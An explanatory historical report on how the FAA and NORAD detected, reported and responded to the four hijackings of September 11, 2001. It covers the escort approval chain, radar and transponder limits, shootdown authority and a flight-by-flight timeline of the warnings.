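# FAA–NORAD coordination failures and shootdown authority on September 11, 2001

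## What did the FAA and NORAD do, and what could each of them see?

On the morning of September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers from the Islamist network al Qaeda seized four domestic flights that had just left Boston, Newark and Washington. They flew two into the towers of the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon, the military's headquarters. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Almost three thousand people died. The military launched fighters during the attacks, but they intercepted none of the four aircraft, and the air defenders received authorization to shoot down an airliner only after the last one had crashed.

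The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the civilian agency that runs US air traffic control. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint US–Canadian military command that defends the continent's airspace. On September 11, the FAA was tracking domestic flights and NORAD had the armed fighters, so neither could do much about a hijacked airliner without the other.

The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission) was an independent, nonpartisan panel that published its final report on the attacks in July 2004. The main sources on the FAA and NORAD are the report's first chapter, *We Have Some Planes*, and a staff monograph published in the Rutgers Law Review (2011), because the commission's staff built both from tapes, logs and radar data, some of which they got only by subpoena.

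### The FAA

The FAA's daily job was to keep aircraft from colliding while moving as many as possible. In 2001 it did this with nearly 26,000 controllers, more than 400 airport towers, 195 approach control facilities and 22 regional Centers, according to the staff monograph in the Rutgers Law Review.

Several air traffic control facilities handle an ordinary flight in turn. Controllers in the airport tower handle the takeoff. At a big airport, they quickly pass the plane to a Terminal Radar Approach Control (TRACON), whose radar has a short range but a sharp picture. About 30 miles out, the TRACON hands the flight to an Air Route Traffic Control Center ("Center"), which controls high-altitude traffic over a large region. Each Center splits its airspace into sectors, and one controller may watch many planes at once. The Indianapolis controller who took over American Airlines Flight 77 that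 morning had fourteen other planes in his sector, according to *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement that preceded the final report.

The chain of command ran from the controller to a supervisor and the Center's managers, then to one of seven regional offices, and then to FAA headquarters in Washington. Headquarters ran an operations center that received reports of accidents and hijackings. Staff at the FAA's Herndon Command Center in Virginia oversaw daily air traffic nationwide and kept the volume manageable for the Centers.

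Controllers were trained to keep planes apart. Their training did not cover steering one aircraft toward another, and many had little experience with fast military jets, according to *The First 109 Minutes*, an Air Force history of the attacks (Jones, 2011).

Each Center largely ran its own airspace using its own information. The Centers in Boston, New York, Cleveland and Indianapolis did most of the monitoring of the hijacked planes, and the staff of each knew only part of what was happening. A controller who suspected trouble told a supervisor, and the report was then passed up toward the regional office, Herndon and headquarters. Other Centers received it only if someone decided to send it to them. When Boston Center reported the first hijacking, of American Airlines Flight 11, managers at Herndon set up a conference call so that Boston's staff could explain the situation to New York and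 Cleveland, but Indianapolis was not on the call.

That gap mattered at 8:56, when American 77 disappeared from the Indianapolis controller's screen. American 11 had hit the World Trade Center ten minutes earlier, but he did not know about the crash or any hijacking. He called the plane and then the airline without success, and concluded that the plane had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure and was gone. Indianapolis Center then asked the West Virginia State Police whether anyone had reported a downed aircraft. Its staff learned of the other hijackings only around 9:20.

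His guess was reasonable. The 9/11 Commission explained that controllers were used to planes drifting off course or losing radio contact for a while, and that transponder signals occasionally dropped out too. Losing radio and transponder at the same time was rare and normally meant a catastrophic failure or a crash. Boston's controllers knew they had a hijacking because they had heard a hijacker's voice on their frequency. The Indianapolis controller had only a blank patch of screen, though he might well have interpreted it differently if he had known about the attacks in New York.

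### NORAD

The United States and Canada created NORAD in the late 1950s to stop Soviet bombers. Jones writes that it had about 1,200 interceptors by 1960. The Soviet Union then came to rely more on missiles than on bombers, budgets tightened, and by the mid-1970s the Department of Defense had cut the force to about 300. The end of the Cold War brought another round of cuts. In February 1993 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the country no longer needed a large force dedicated to air defense. He recommended sharply reducing or eliminating the Air National Guard units assigned to air defense and making it a second duty for ordinary fighter and training squadrons. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, endorsed the idea a year later.

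By September 2001, the continental United States had only seven alert sites, bases that keep armed fighters ready to launch within minutes. Each had two fighters, for a total of fourteen, and some NORAD commanders already worried that this was too few. The 9/11 Commission put the Cold War peak at 26 sites. Major General Paul Weaver, who directed the Air National Guard in 2001, gave a much higher figure, "well over 100", in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Return of NORAD* (2002). Weaver's figure is undated, and the two may refer to different decades or count different things.

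NORAD's chain of command was simpler than the FAA's. NORAD had three regions, for Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. The Continental Region, headquartered at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, commanded three sectors. One of them, the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) in Rome, New York, was responsible for the airspace in which all four hijackings took place. NEADS reported to the Continental Region, which reported to NORAD headquarters in Colorado Springs. Headquarters ran its operations from a center in nearby Cheyenne Mountain, which dealt with the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. The Pentagon center links commanders to the president and the secretary of defense.

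On the operations floor at NEADS, a mission crew commander took reports from technicians at radar consoles and made the tactical decisions. In an exercise or a real emergency, a battle commander took charge above him and spoke directly to the Continental Region's commander. On September 11, the battle commander was Colonel Robert Marr.

Of these three levels, only the sector had radar. The Continental Region's operations center relied on telephones, typed chat logs, and computer terminals showing tracks that people had entered by hand. Cheyenne Mountain had no direct feed from either the FAA's radars or NORAD's own. The generals in Florida and Colorado therefore relied on what others told them, and reports of a particular aircraft's position usually came from NEADS.

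For fighters, NEADS could call on two of the seven alert sites:

- Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, with two F-15s, about 153 miles from New York City.
- Langley Air Force Base in Hampton, Virginia, with two F-16s.

The four alert fighters at Otis and Langley stood ready around the clock. Many other fighters were at bases around the country, but they did not belong to NORAD, and their units would have needed time to arm them and organize crews. During a hijacking in 1993, NEADS launched F-15s from Otis and F-16s from Atlantic City, New Jersey, which lies between Otis and Langley, but by 2001 the Atlantic City site had lost its alert role.

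All seven sites were on the Pacific, Gulf and Atlantic coasts because NORAD's planners expected an attack to come from abroad. "Never did we believe the threat would come from within," Weaver said after the attacks. Some planners had considered that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, and NORAD ran exercises against that threat in the late 1990s. But the exercise planners assumed that the aircraft would take off outside the United States, which would leave time to identify it and launch interceptors.

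### Transponders and radar echoes

An aircraft's transponder transmits a coded signal that gives its identity and altitude. Federal rules required every aircraft above 10,000 feet to use one, and an airliner with a working transponder appears on a controller's screen with a label attached. A primary radar return is the echo of the radar's signal off an object. It shows the object's position but not its identity or altitude.

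Controllers at the Centers relied so heavily on transponders that they usually kept primary returns (raw radar echoes) off their screens, though they could change the display to show them. Hiding them made sense at high altitude, where every plane was supposed to identify itself and primary returns added little. TRACON and tower controllers handled a wider mix of low-flying aircraft and often used both primary returns and transponder signals.

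NORAD's radars formed what officers called a fence, looking outward for bombers and missiles. Lieutenant General Ken Pennie, NORAD's deputy commander, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that, under the old reasoning, things were already pretty bad by the time a bomber had got past the fence. Domestic airliners counted as "friendly by origin", in the words of a NORAD spokesman. NORAD also did not have constant access to the displays FAA controllers used for the interior of the country. NEADS technicians could search their scopes for an unlabeled echo inland, but they first needed somebody, normally the FAA, to tell them roughly where to look.

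The hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the four aircraft, and the effect on the FAA varied considerably from flight to flight.

When American 11's transponder stopped transmitting at 8:21, Boston Center could no longer see the plane's altitude. Controllers cleared other planes out of its way and asked nearby pilots to look for it. The crew of United Airlines Flight 175, which was hijacked minutes later, were among those who reported seeing it.

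United 93 was the easiest of the hijacked planes to track. Cleveland Center lost the plane's transponder signal at 9:41, but the controller already knew the flight was in trouble and was watching it closely. He found the plane on primary radar, checked its position against sightings from other aircraft, and followed it as it turned east and then south.

The same search went badly for American 77. The controller at Indianapolis Center looked for an echo, but none appeared on the Center's screens for 8 minutes and 13 seconds after the plane's transponder went off. The commission's investigators later reconstructed the radar data and found that FAA equipment had tracked the plane throughout that time. The data did not reach the screens because of the way the software processed it and because primary coverage in the area was poor. When an echo did appear, at 9:05, the plane had turned around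 and was east of its last known position, while the people still searching were looking west and southwest. Managers did not ask the Center's other controllers to turn on their primary displays and help. American 77 flew toward Washington for 36 minutes before TRACON controllers at Dulles airport, whom Herndon had warned to watch for unidentified echoes, noticed one moving east at high speed. They could not tell what aircraft it was.

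United 175 was the only one of the four hijacked planes whose transponder stayed on. Its transponder code changed twice within a minute at 8:47, but nobody noticed for about four minutes. The New York Center controller handling the flight was also responsible for American 11 and was busy looking for that plane, not knowing that it had just hit the North Tower.

Losing a transponder signal was worse for NEADS, because its technicians had no earlier track to work from. They were still searching their scopes for American 11 when they heard that a plane had hit the World Trade Center. Later they picked up an unknown echo near Washington, but it faded before they could use it. The FAA wrongly suspected that Delta Air Lines Flight 1989 had also been hijacked. Its transponder stayed on, and NEADS tracked it continuously until it landed in Cleveland. The sector's equipment could therefore track an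 airliner over the interior of the country if the airliner was broadcasting its identity and somebody had told NEADS to watch it.

### The four flights

Heavy traffic at Newark delayed United 93's takeoff by more than 25 minutes, so all four planes were in the air together for only about five minutes before the first crash. The hijackers held United 175 for roughly 17 to 21 minutes, American 77 for about three quarters of an hour, and the other two planes for lengths of time in between. The times below are the 9/11 Commission's, in Eastern Daylight Time. Jones puts the first crash 15 seconds earlier, at 8:46:25.

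| Flight and route | Takeoff | Likely takeover | Crash | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11, Boston to Los Angeles | 7:59 | 8:14 or shortly after | 8:46:40 | North Tower, World Trade Center |
| United 175, Boston to Los Angeles | 8:14 | 8:42–8:46 | 9:03:11 | South Tower, World Trade Center |
| American 77, Washington Dulles to Los Angeles | 8:20 | 8:51–8:54 | 9:37:46 | Pentagon |
| United 93, Newark to San Francisco | 8:42 | 9:28 | 10:03:11 | Field in Shanksville, Pennsylvania |

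## What was supposed to happen when an airliner was hijacked?

In 2001, US law treated a hijacking as a crime in progress and put the FAA in charge of the response. The FAA administrator had "exclusive responsibility" for directing law enforcement on a hijacked plane from when its doors closed after boarding until they opened to let passengers off. Other agencies, including the military, had to help if the administrator asked.

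The agreement between the United States and Canada in force at the time gave NORAD the task of "providing surveillance and control" of both countries' airspace, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*, the endnotes to its final report. In a hijacking, however, NORAD's fighters would normally take off only after the FAA had asked the Pentagon for an escort and the secretary of defense had approved.

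Two documents set out the steps for responding to a hijacking. The FAA's *Special Military Operations* (1998), also known as Order 7610.4J, has a chapter on escorting hijacked aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Aircraft Piracy (Hijacking) and Destruction of Derelict Airborne Objects* (2001), an instruction numbered CJCSI 3610.01A and issued on June 1, covers the Pentagon's side. The Pentagon's National Military Command Center (NMCC) was the military's point of contact for hijackings, a role based on a 1978 memorandum on aircraft piracy between the Departments of Transportation and Defense.

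### Twelve handoffs

The FAA based its guidance to controllers on the assumption that a pilot would start the response to a hijacking by reporting it over the radio or setting the transponder to 7500, the universal hijacking code. Flight attendants' training likewise emphasized communicating with the cockpit crew. On September 11, none of the four crews sent the code.

Without a pilot's report, a controller would take longer to suspect a hijacking. Controllers who lost contact with a plane were supposed to keep calling it and to try the airline and other pilots nearby. The 9/11 Commission found that these attempts could go on for five minutes or more before anyone became alarmed. Terry Biggio, a manager at Boston Center, told the commission's investigators that American 11's loss of radio contact and transponder signal and its change of course were together serious enough for him to call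 the regional office. But he doubted that his staff would have labeled the flight a hijacking without hearing the threat from the cockpit.

Once someone suspected a hijacking, the request for fighters had to go through the following steps. The regional and sector headquarters listed are the ones that applied on September 11.

| Handoff | From | To | What the sender had to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
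| 1 | Controller | Supervisor | Learn of a hijacking or suspect one |
| 2 | Supervisor | Center's operations manager | Nothing to approve |
| 3 | Center | Regional operations center | Judge the incident serious enough to report |
| 4 | Regional operations center | FAA headquarters operations center | Nothing to approve |
| 5 | Headquarters operations center | FAA hijack coordinator | Nothing to approve |
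| 6 | Hijack coordinator | NMCC | Confirm the hijacking and ask for an escort |
| 7 | NMCC | Secretary of defense | Find out whether suitable fighters were available |
| 8 | Secretary of defense | NMCC | Approve the request |
| 9 | NMCC | NORAD headquarters | Pass on the approval |
| 10 | NORAD headquarters | Continental Region | Work out which region the plane was in |
| 11 | Continental Region | NEADS | Choose the sector and the fighters |
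| 12 | NEADS | Alert site | Order the launch |

The important decision on the civilian side belonged to the hijack coordinator, who was the director of the FAA's Office of Civil Aviation Security or the director's designee. The coordinator was to request an escort only for a "confirmed" hijacking, not a suspected one.

At the NMCC, the request went to the deputy director for operations, who linked the FAA with military commanders. This officer asked NORAD or another command whether it had suitable aircraft, then forwarded the request to the secretary of defense. If the FAA wanted some other kind of help, the officer first had to check whether the police or a commercial supplier could reasonably provide it. This check made sense for borrowing equipment during a standoff at an airport, the sort of hijacking the procedure seems designed for.

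If each handoff took two minutes, which would be quick for a process that included finding the secretary of defense, the order would take 24 minutes to reach the alert site. Boston Center's controller recognized the hijacking of American 11 about 22 minutes before the plane hit the North Tower.

After approval, the NMCC would tell the FAA's hijack coordinator which squadron it had assigned and authorize direct contact between the FAA and that unit. The coordinator would tell the Center, which would give the military the plane's location, direction, altitude and type, along with a recommended flight plan for reaching it. The controllers tracking the hijacked plane would therefore talk to the officers who had the fighters only after Washington had settled everything else. On September 11, Boston Center's managers bypassed this procedure and called NEADS themselves.

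Such a call was technically possible. At a June hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004), its staff said that most Centers had a civilian employee who coordinated with NORAD, though for situations like training exercises. The managers could also have justified the call by citing the foreword of the FAA order, which directs staff to use "their best judgment" when no specific procedure covers a situation.

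Another chapter of the same order set out a shorter process for suspected drug smugglers. The US Customs Service or another law enforcement agency could ask NORAD to follow a suspected smuggler's plane, and NORAD would respond with the FAA's agreement. That chapter has no step for the NMCC or the secretary of defense.

### What the fighters would do

The FAA wanted an escort to track the plane, report anything unusual, and help with search and rescue in an emergency. The FAA order describes the mission in some detail.

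When the fighter pilot first made contact, the control tower would explain that this was a hijack escort and ask for an "armament safety check", the chapter's only mention of weapons. FAA controllers would then direct the fighter themselves wherever their radar covered the hijacked plane. They would bring the fighter to the plane's altitude at least 30 miles out, then have it approach from the rear and take a position five miles directly behind, at the same speed and heading. A sample instruction for the pilot reads: "Remain out of sight from cockpit or cabin, and report all actions observed."

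Controllers had to speak to the fighter on a separate frequency so that the hijackers would not overhear. If the hijacked plane descended to land, the fighter would stay out of the airport's approach airspace and circle at an assigned place until it received instructions. If the fighter pilot lost radio contact with the controllers, the mission ended at once. No step in the procedure called for the pilot to fly between the airliner and a target.

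The 9/11 Commission wrote that the procedure did not contemplate an intercept. That is right in substance, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did list "intercept" among the kinds of help that military personnel could provide. They used the word to mean finding a hijacked plane and getting close enough to follow it, not forcing it to turn or firing on it.

The Joint Chiefs' instruction also prohibited using military aircraft "as platforms for gunfire or the use of other weapons against suspected hijackers". The same paragraph also bars military personnel from searches, seizures and arrests, so the rule was apparently meant to keep them out of police work. It does not seem to have been written with a suicide attack in mind, but a pilot or duty officer who looked up the rules for a hijacking would have found a ban on shooting with no stated exceptions.

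### Three assumptions

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the procedure depended on three assumptions:

- The hijacked plane would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear.
- There would be time to work through the FAA's and NORAD's chains of command.
- The hijackers would not be planning to kill themselves and use the plane as a missile.

Under the written procedures, FAA staff were to make every attempt to have the hijacked plane transmit code 7500 so that NORAD could track it. If the plane was outside NORAD's radar coverage, the Center had to report its call sign, position, heading, speed and altitude to the NORAD sector. A controller following only an unlabeled radar echo could not have reported the altitude.

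The escort procedure sets no deadline for any of the handoffs, though it requires the FAA to notify the NMCC "by the most expeditious means".

Details of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's hijacking rules reflected the expectation that hijackers wanted to go somewhere. If a plane was bound for Cuba, commanders could end the escort south of 24 degrees north to stay out of Cuban airspace. The Joint Chiefs suggested that crews of hijacked military planes persuade the hijackers to give up, or offer them a better alternative, such as landing in a neutral country instead of an unfriendly one.

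These expectations were reasonable given the FAA's experience. Nobody had hijacked a plane inside the United States since 1991, and the FAA considered sabotage the greatest threat to civil aviation. In most of the hijackings that officials remembered, the hijackers had held passengers hostage and negotiated. A discreet escort suited those negotiations because an armed jet alongside the cockpit could frighten a hijacker into doing something worse. The commission's judgment that the procedure was "unsuited in every respect" applies to September 11, and it would be unfair to extend it to every earlier hijacking.

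### Lufthansa 592

The last hijacking before 2001 that involved American controllers, FAA management and the military went much as the procedure's designers expected. In February 1993, a lone Ethiopian man seeking political asylum took over Lufthansa Flight 592 from Frankfurt to Cairo. He held the pilot hostage with a starter pistol and had the plane flown to New York. Canadian jets escorted it part of the way, then handed over to F-15s from Otis, which followed it to John F. Kennedy airport, where the FBI took charge. The hijacking lasted eleven hours, and nobody was hurt.

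In the earlier hijacking, the agencies took 2 hours and 20 minutes to form a joint conference after the FAA first heard of it. On September 11, Boston Center's managers began reporting the hijacking of American 11 up the FAA's chain at about 8:25. With the same delay, a conference would have started at 10:45, which was 42 minutes after the last of the four planes had crashed.

That is not a fair measure of how fast the agencies could have moved, because the Lufthansa plane had an ocean to cross and they could take their time without harm. But the case was also the only real hijacking to test the air defenders in recent memory, and no one would have learned from it that the chain of approvals was too slow.

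Several people who were on duty during the 1993 Lufthansa hijacking were also on duty on September 11. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Duffy led the Otis fighters in both 1993 and 2001. Robert Marr, the battle commander at NEADS on September 11, had been the fighter officer on the commander's staff there during the Lufthansa hijacking. James Fox, who directed the fighters in 1993, supervised the weapons team in 2001, and Joseph McCain, an identification technician in 1993, was assisting the mission crew commander. The same people were there because the Air National Guard often keeps people in one unit for many years.

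They had as much practical experience of escorting hijacked airliners as almost anyone, and they had learned from it to find the plane, identify it by type and tail number, and follow it until the police could deal with it on the ground.

### Did the 2001 revision take power away from commanders?

The Joint Chiefs' instruction appeared about three months before the attacks. Some critics of the official account find the date suspicious and argue that the Pentagon took away commanders' power to respond to hijackings just before they needed it. This claim can be checked by comparing the 2001 text with the instruction of the same name that it replaced, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Aircraft Piracy (Hijacking) and Destruction of Derelict Airborne Objects* (1997).

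The main provisions were already in place in 1997. The NMCC had to forward "all requests or proposals" for military help in a hijacking to the secretary of defense for approval. The paragraph on the deputy director's duties made an exception for "immediate responses." The ban on using military aircraft as gun platforms was also there, in nearly the same words.

In 2001, the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept the exception in the paragraph on duties and also added it to the main policy paragraph on hijackings, which had no exception in the 1997 text. If anything, this made it easier to see that commanders could sometimes act on their own.

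It is less clear how much commanders could do on their own authority. In military usage, an immediate response is roughly what a local commander does without approval when lives are at risk and there is no time to ask for it. Neither version of the instruction defines the phrase, and both refer to a separate Defense Department directive on helping civil authorities. Neither version settles whether launching fighters to follow a hijacked airliner would have qualified, and firing on one would have been a much larger step.

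The Joint Chiefs' own list of changes in 2001 is routine. They added drones to the examples of derelict flying objects, moved the text of the relevant laws into the references, replaced one abbreviation for NORAD's American element with "NORAD" in various places, and cited the FAA's 1998 order.

The 1997 and 2001 versions differed in a few other ways. The 1997 version called the fighters "chase aircraft" and included instructions for staying unseen, partly so that they would not set off the airliner's collision warning system. The 2001 version called them "escort aircraft" and dropped those instructions. It also specified that the FAA's hijack coordinator would contact the NMCC directly, which the FAA had required since 1998. The only real softening concerned attempts to hijack the military's own planes, which crews "will" resist under the 1997 policy and "will, if practicable" resist under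 the 2001 one.

The claim is therefore wrong about the 2001 revision. The two texts cannot show what commanders were free to do before July 1997, when the earlier one replaced three memoranda from 1990 and 1992.

### Who could order an airliner shot down?

The title of the Joint Chiefs' instruction misleadingly mentions both hijacking and destruction. Its provisions on destruction cover only unmanned objects, such as stray balloons, kites, rockets and drones. Even for these, the NMCC had to seek the secretary of defense's approval unless the immediate-response exception applied. Neither the instruction nor the FAA's chapter on escorts contains a procedure for destroying a plane with people on board.

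According to the 9/11 Commission, military officers understood that an order to shoot down an airliner would have to come from the National Command Authority (the president and the secretary of defense). The question came up in 1998, when Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, ran a tabletop exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and took off on a suicide mission to Washington. Military officials taking part said they could launch fighters from Langley to chase it but would need "executive" orders to shoot it down.

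A real case came in October 1999, when the pilots and passengers of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost consciousness and the plane flew on by itself until it crashed. The 9/11 Commission, citing an interview with General Richard Myers, who commanded NORAD at the time, reports that NORAD had received authority to shoot down the plane but did not use it. The one-sentence citation does not identify who gave the authority or whether it extended beyond that flight. The simplest reading is that national leaders delegated the decision for that emergency, which would be consistent with the general rule. A standing power to shoot down civilian aircraft would be hard to reconcile with the answer in Clarke's exercise a year earlier.

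The Stewart flight also suggests roughly how long notification normally took. NORAD's southeastern sector heard about the problem 28 minutes after the plane's last routine radio call. The equivalent delay for American 11 was 25 minutes, even though Boston Center had not followed the prescribed chain. The commission compared the two because people had alleged that NORAD reacted faster to Stewart's plane, and it found no significant difference.

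### What the exercises rehearsed

NORAD's exercises often included a hijacking, but they did little to test the procedure. Miles Kara, a former member of the commission's staff who examined the exercise records, describes these hijackings as "notional, a paper exercise" in *9-11* (2009), an essay on training and war games. At NEADS, the staff running the exercise played the part of the higher headquarters, so the crew on the operations floor could practice its own work without anybody having to find an FAA hijack coordinator or get a decision from the secretary of defense.

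According to the 9/11 Commission, the planners of the late-1990s exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons had no intelligence of an actual plot of this kind and were mostly worried about aircraft carrying weapons of mass destruction. The plane always came from abroad, so the scenario resembled NORAD's old problem of stopping a bomber more than it resembled a hijacking. The commission found that before September 11 NORAD had not recognized the threat of terrorists seizing airliners inside the United States and flying them into targets.

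Kara had helped write the official account and was defending it against skeptical readers, so he had a stake in it. But he concluded that the exercises did not prepare NORAD, or the rest of the government, for what happened, a finding unflattering to the military.

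## When did the military learn of each hijacking, and where did the warnings stop?

FAA headquarters did not ask the Pentagon to send fighters after any of the four hijacked planes. NEADS received its warnings by phone from the FAA's Centers, too late for them to be of much use. It had nine minutes' notice of American 11's hijacking before the plane crashed. Its staff heard about United 175 at about the moment the plane hit the South Tower. About four minutes before American 77 hit the Pentagon, they heard that the plane was missing, but not that it had been hijacked. They heard about United 93 four minutes after it crashed.

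The clock times in the table are the 9/11 Commission's, and each lag is the difference between two of them. The "suspected" column gives the time when staff at a Center first treated the flight as a probable hijacking. These times involve some judgment because suspicion usually grew over several minutes.

| Flight | Center suspected a hijacking | FAA headquarters knew | NEADS knew | Crash | Suspicion to NEADS | NEADS to crash |
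|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:32 | 8:37:52 | 8:46:40 | 13 minutes | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:55 | Not before the crash (Herndon heard at 9:01–9:02) | 9:03 | 9:03:11 | 8 minutes | None |
| American 77 | 9:20–9:21 | 9:24, as missing | 9:34, as missing | 9:37:46 | 13 minutes | 4 minutes |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes after the crash |

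The 13-minute figure for American 77 makes the FAA's performance look better than it was. Indianapolis Center lost track of the plane at 8:56, 38 minutes before NEADS heard anything about it.

### American 11

American 11's pilots stopped answering at 8:14, when Boston Center's controller told them to climb to 35,000 feet. He kept calling and also tried the emergency frequency. When the transponder went off at 8:21, he told his supervisor he thought something was seriously wrong. Neither of them suspected a hijacking, and the supervisor told him to follow the standard procedure for a plane that has lost radio contact.

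People at American Airlines already knew more than the controllers did. Betty Ong, a flight attendant on the plane, phoned an airline reservations office in North Carolina and at 8:19 reported that someone had been stabbed, that the cockpit wasn't answering and that the plane had probably been hijacked. The manager on duty at the airline's operations center in Texas heard about her call at 8:21. The airline contacted Boston Center at 8:29, but controllers there had already discovered the hijacking.

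A hijacker tried to speak to the passengers but probably broadcast to the controllers by mistake. The controller could not make out his first message, at 8:24:38, which included the words "We have some planes." Seconds later, the controller heard the hijacker warn people not to move and realized the plane had been hijacked. The Center's manager had a specialist pull the tape of the first message and listen to it closely.

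Boston's managers reported the hijacking up the chain, as the procedure required, and called Herndon at 8:28. When Herndon called the operations center at FAA headquarters at 8:32, the duty officer replied that security staff there had just begun discussing the hijacking with the New England regional office. The news had therefore reached headquarters by two routes in about seven minutes, more than fourteen minutes before the crash.

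The warning stopped at FAA headquarters, where someone should have called the NMCC to ask for an escort but nobody did. The commission found no evidence that the FAA told any other agency in Washington about the hijacking before the plane hit the North Tower. Nobody had told Jane Garvey, the FAA administrator, or Monte Belger, her acting deputy, of a confirmed hijacking when they learned from television that a plane had crashed.

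One reason may be that the job of hijack coordinator was mostly nominal. According to *Correspondent's Corner*, an article on Miles Kara's website, one witness identified Lee Longmire as the acting coordinator that morning. Longmire recalled that he was mainly responsible for coordinating the FAA's response to a hijacking, but it is unclear from his account whether he knew he formally held the role. The FAA had not practiced the role and had no proven line to the Defense Department for this purpose.

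Without waiting for headquarters, Boston's managers tried at 8:34 to reach the military through an FAA facility on Cape Cod. They also tried Atlantic City, not knowing that the base there had lost its alert fighters. At 8:37:52 they reached NEADS, told the technician who answered that a hijacked plane was heading for New York, and asked for "some F-16s or something". The technician asked whether this was real or an exercise. According to one of Kara's *9-11* essays, a log kept at NEADS gives 8:40 as the time of notification, but the tape of the call is better evidence.

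Marr, the battle commander at NEADS, ordered the two Otis pilots to battle stations, which meant sitting in their cockpits ready to launch. He then phoned Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded the Continental Region, for permission to launch them. Arnold later recalled telling him to go ahead and that they would "get authorities later". Together, Boston's managers and Arnold had skipped most of the approvals in the written procedure. NEADS ordered the launch at 8:46, and the fighters were airborne at 8:53, six minutes after the crash.

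Even with these shortcuts, Boston did not reach NEADS until 13 minutes after the controller recognized the hijacking. Its managers spent almost four of those minutes trying to find someone in the military to talk to.

New York Center had the same difficulty. Its staff gave the New York TRACON American 11's current position, and controllers there found the plane on radar at about 8:43, according to Kara's *What’s New Archive 2011* (2011). NEADS, which did not know where to send its fighters, could have used that position. But New York Center's military desk did not dial NEADS until 8:49, more than two minutes after the plane had hit the North Tower. According to another *9-11* essay by Kara, dialing took 28 seconds, NEADS answered on the second ring, and the whole call lasted 87 seconds. The caller only wanted to know which number and desk the Center's managers should contact to ask for fighters.

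### United 175

By then hijackers had also taken United 175. At about 8:42 one of its pilots told New York Center that, as they left Boston, the crew had heard someone key a microphone and tell everyone to stay in their seats. The controller said he would pass the report along. It was the crew's last message, and the hijackers attacked within about four minutes.

The controller, who was still looking for American 11, noticed the changed transponder code at 8:51. He called the plane repeatedly from 8:52 and checked that his own radio equipment was working. At 8:53 he told another controller, "we may have a hijack". He spent the next several minutes handing his other flights to colleagues and moving planes out of the way.

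At about 8:55 the controller in charge told a New York Center manager that she believed hijackers had also taken United 175. The manager tried to tell the regional managers but was told that they were discussing a hijacked aircraft and "refused to be disturbed". The 9/11 Commission presumed this was American 11, which had crashed nine minutes earlier.

Between 9:01 and 9:02, a New York Center manager called Herndon, said that the situation was escalating, and asked to get the military involved. According to the commission's final report, the manager also said that other aircraft might be in "a similar situation". The transcript of the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) attributes that remark to someone at Herndon instead. The commission's staff took it to refer to United 175, which makes sense only if the New York manager said it. Herndon and headquarters received no other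 word of a second hijacking before the second crash.

New York Center phoned NEADS at 9:03, at about the time United 175 hit the South Tower. The 9/11 Commission's staff first put the crash at 9:03:02, and the final report put it at 9:03:11. Either way, the call left NEADS no time to respond.

People outside the FAA had known since 8:52, when a flight attendant on United 175 told a United Airlines office in San Francisco that hijackers had taken the plane and that both pilots were dead. A passenger, Peter Hanson, phoned his father in Connecticut, who called the local police. The commission does not say that either call led to a warning to the FAA or the military.

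The warning about United 175 was held up mainly because people were paying attention to something else. When the controller and his colleagues understood the problem, the regional managers who should have passed it on were busy with another flight, which had already crashed.

### The warning to other pilots

At about the time of the second crash, the specialist reviewing the tape at Boston Center thought the hijacker had said "planes", in the plural. Boston confirmed this to Herndon and the New England regional office at 9:05.

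Boston's controllers told every pilot in their airspace what had happened in New York and advised them to tighten cockpit security. At 9:07 Boston asked Herndon to have the same warning sent to planes nationwide. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Herndon did so. Several FAA officials later told the commission that warning pilots about security was the airlines' job, and a senior manager said it was not the FAA's place to dictate what airlines told their pilots. The commission thought these officials had not properly understood the FAA's responsibility for aviation security. That judgment seems right, since Boston's controllers had just given the warning over the radio.

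The airlines did little better. The commission found no evidence that American sent any warnings to its cockpits. At 9:19, United dispatcher Ed Ballinger began warning his 16 transcontinental flights on his own initiative. He was also still handling United 175, and he did not send the warning to United 93 until 9:23.

The crew of United 93 received United dispatcher Ed Ballinger's warning about cockpit intrusions at 9:24. The captain, Jason Dahl, seemed puzzled and asked Ballinger at 9:26 to confirm it. The hijackers attacked two minutes later. A nationwide alert at 9:07 could have given Dahl about twenty minutes' warning instead of four. Nobody can say whether that would have saved the plane, because FAA rules already required crews to keep the cockpit door closed and locked.

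### American 77

An alert at 9:07 would have been too late for American 77, which hijackers had taken by 8:54. Staff at Indianapolis Center treated its disappearance as an accident. They worked with controllers in other sectors and Centers to keep planes off its expected route west, and called the airline's dispatchers several times. At 9:09 they reported a possible accident to the FAA's Great Lakes regional operations center, which took 15 minutes to pass it to headquarters.

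At 9:08 the Center's operations manager also asked for someone to notify Air Force Search and Rescue at Langley. According to *6.1 FAA Awareness*, the chapter on American 77 in the Rutgers monograph, that office had been notified by 9:15. The commission wrote that the military first heard at 9:34, when NEADS found out, that the plane was missing. By then the Air Force's search and rescue office had known for at least 19 minutes, at a base where two armed fighters stood on alert. But the message was about a probable crash, and it went to people whose job was to look for downed aircraft.

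American Airlines, not Indianapolis, told Herndon that American 77 was missing. A representative mentioned it at about 9:16 during a conversation about American 11, and Herndon called Indianapolis about two minutes later. By 9:20 the Indianapolis staff had begun to doubt that the plane had crashed. By 9:21 Herndon, the airline and some other FAA facilities were looking for it and feared a hijacking.

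American Airlines executives had suspected since shortly before 9:10 that American 77 had been hijacked. But they also thought it might be the plane that had hit the South Tower, in which case it was no longer missing. After 9:30, some people at the FAA were still confused about what had happened to the flight.

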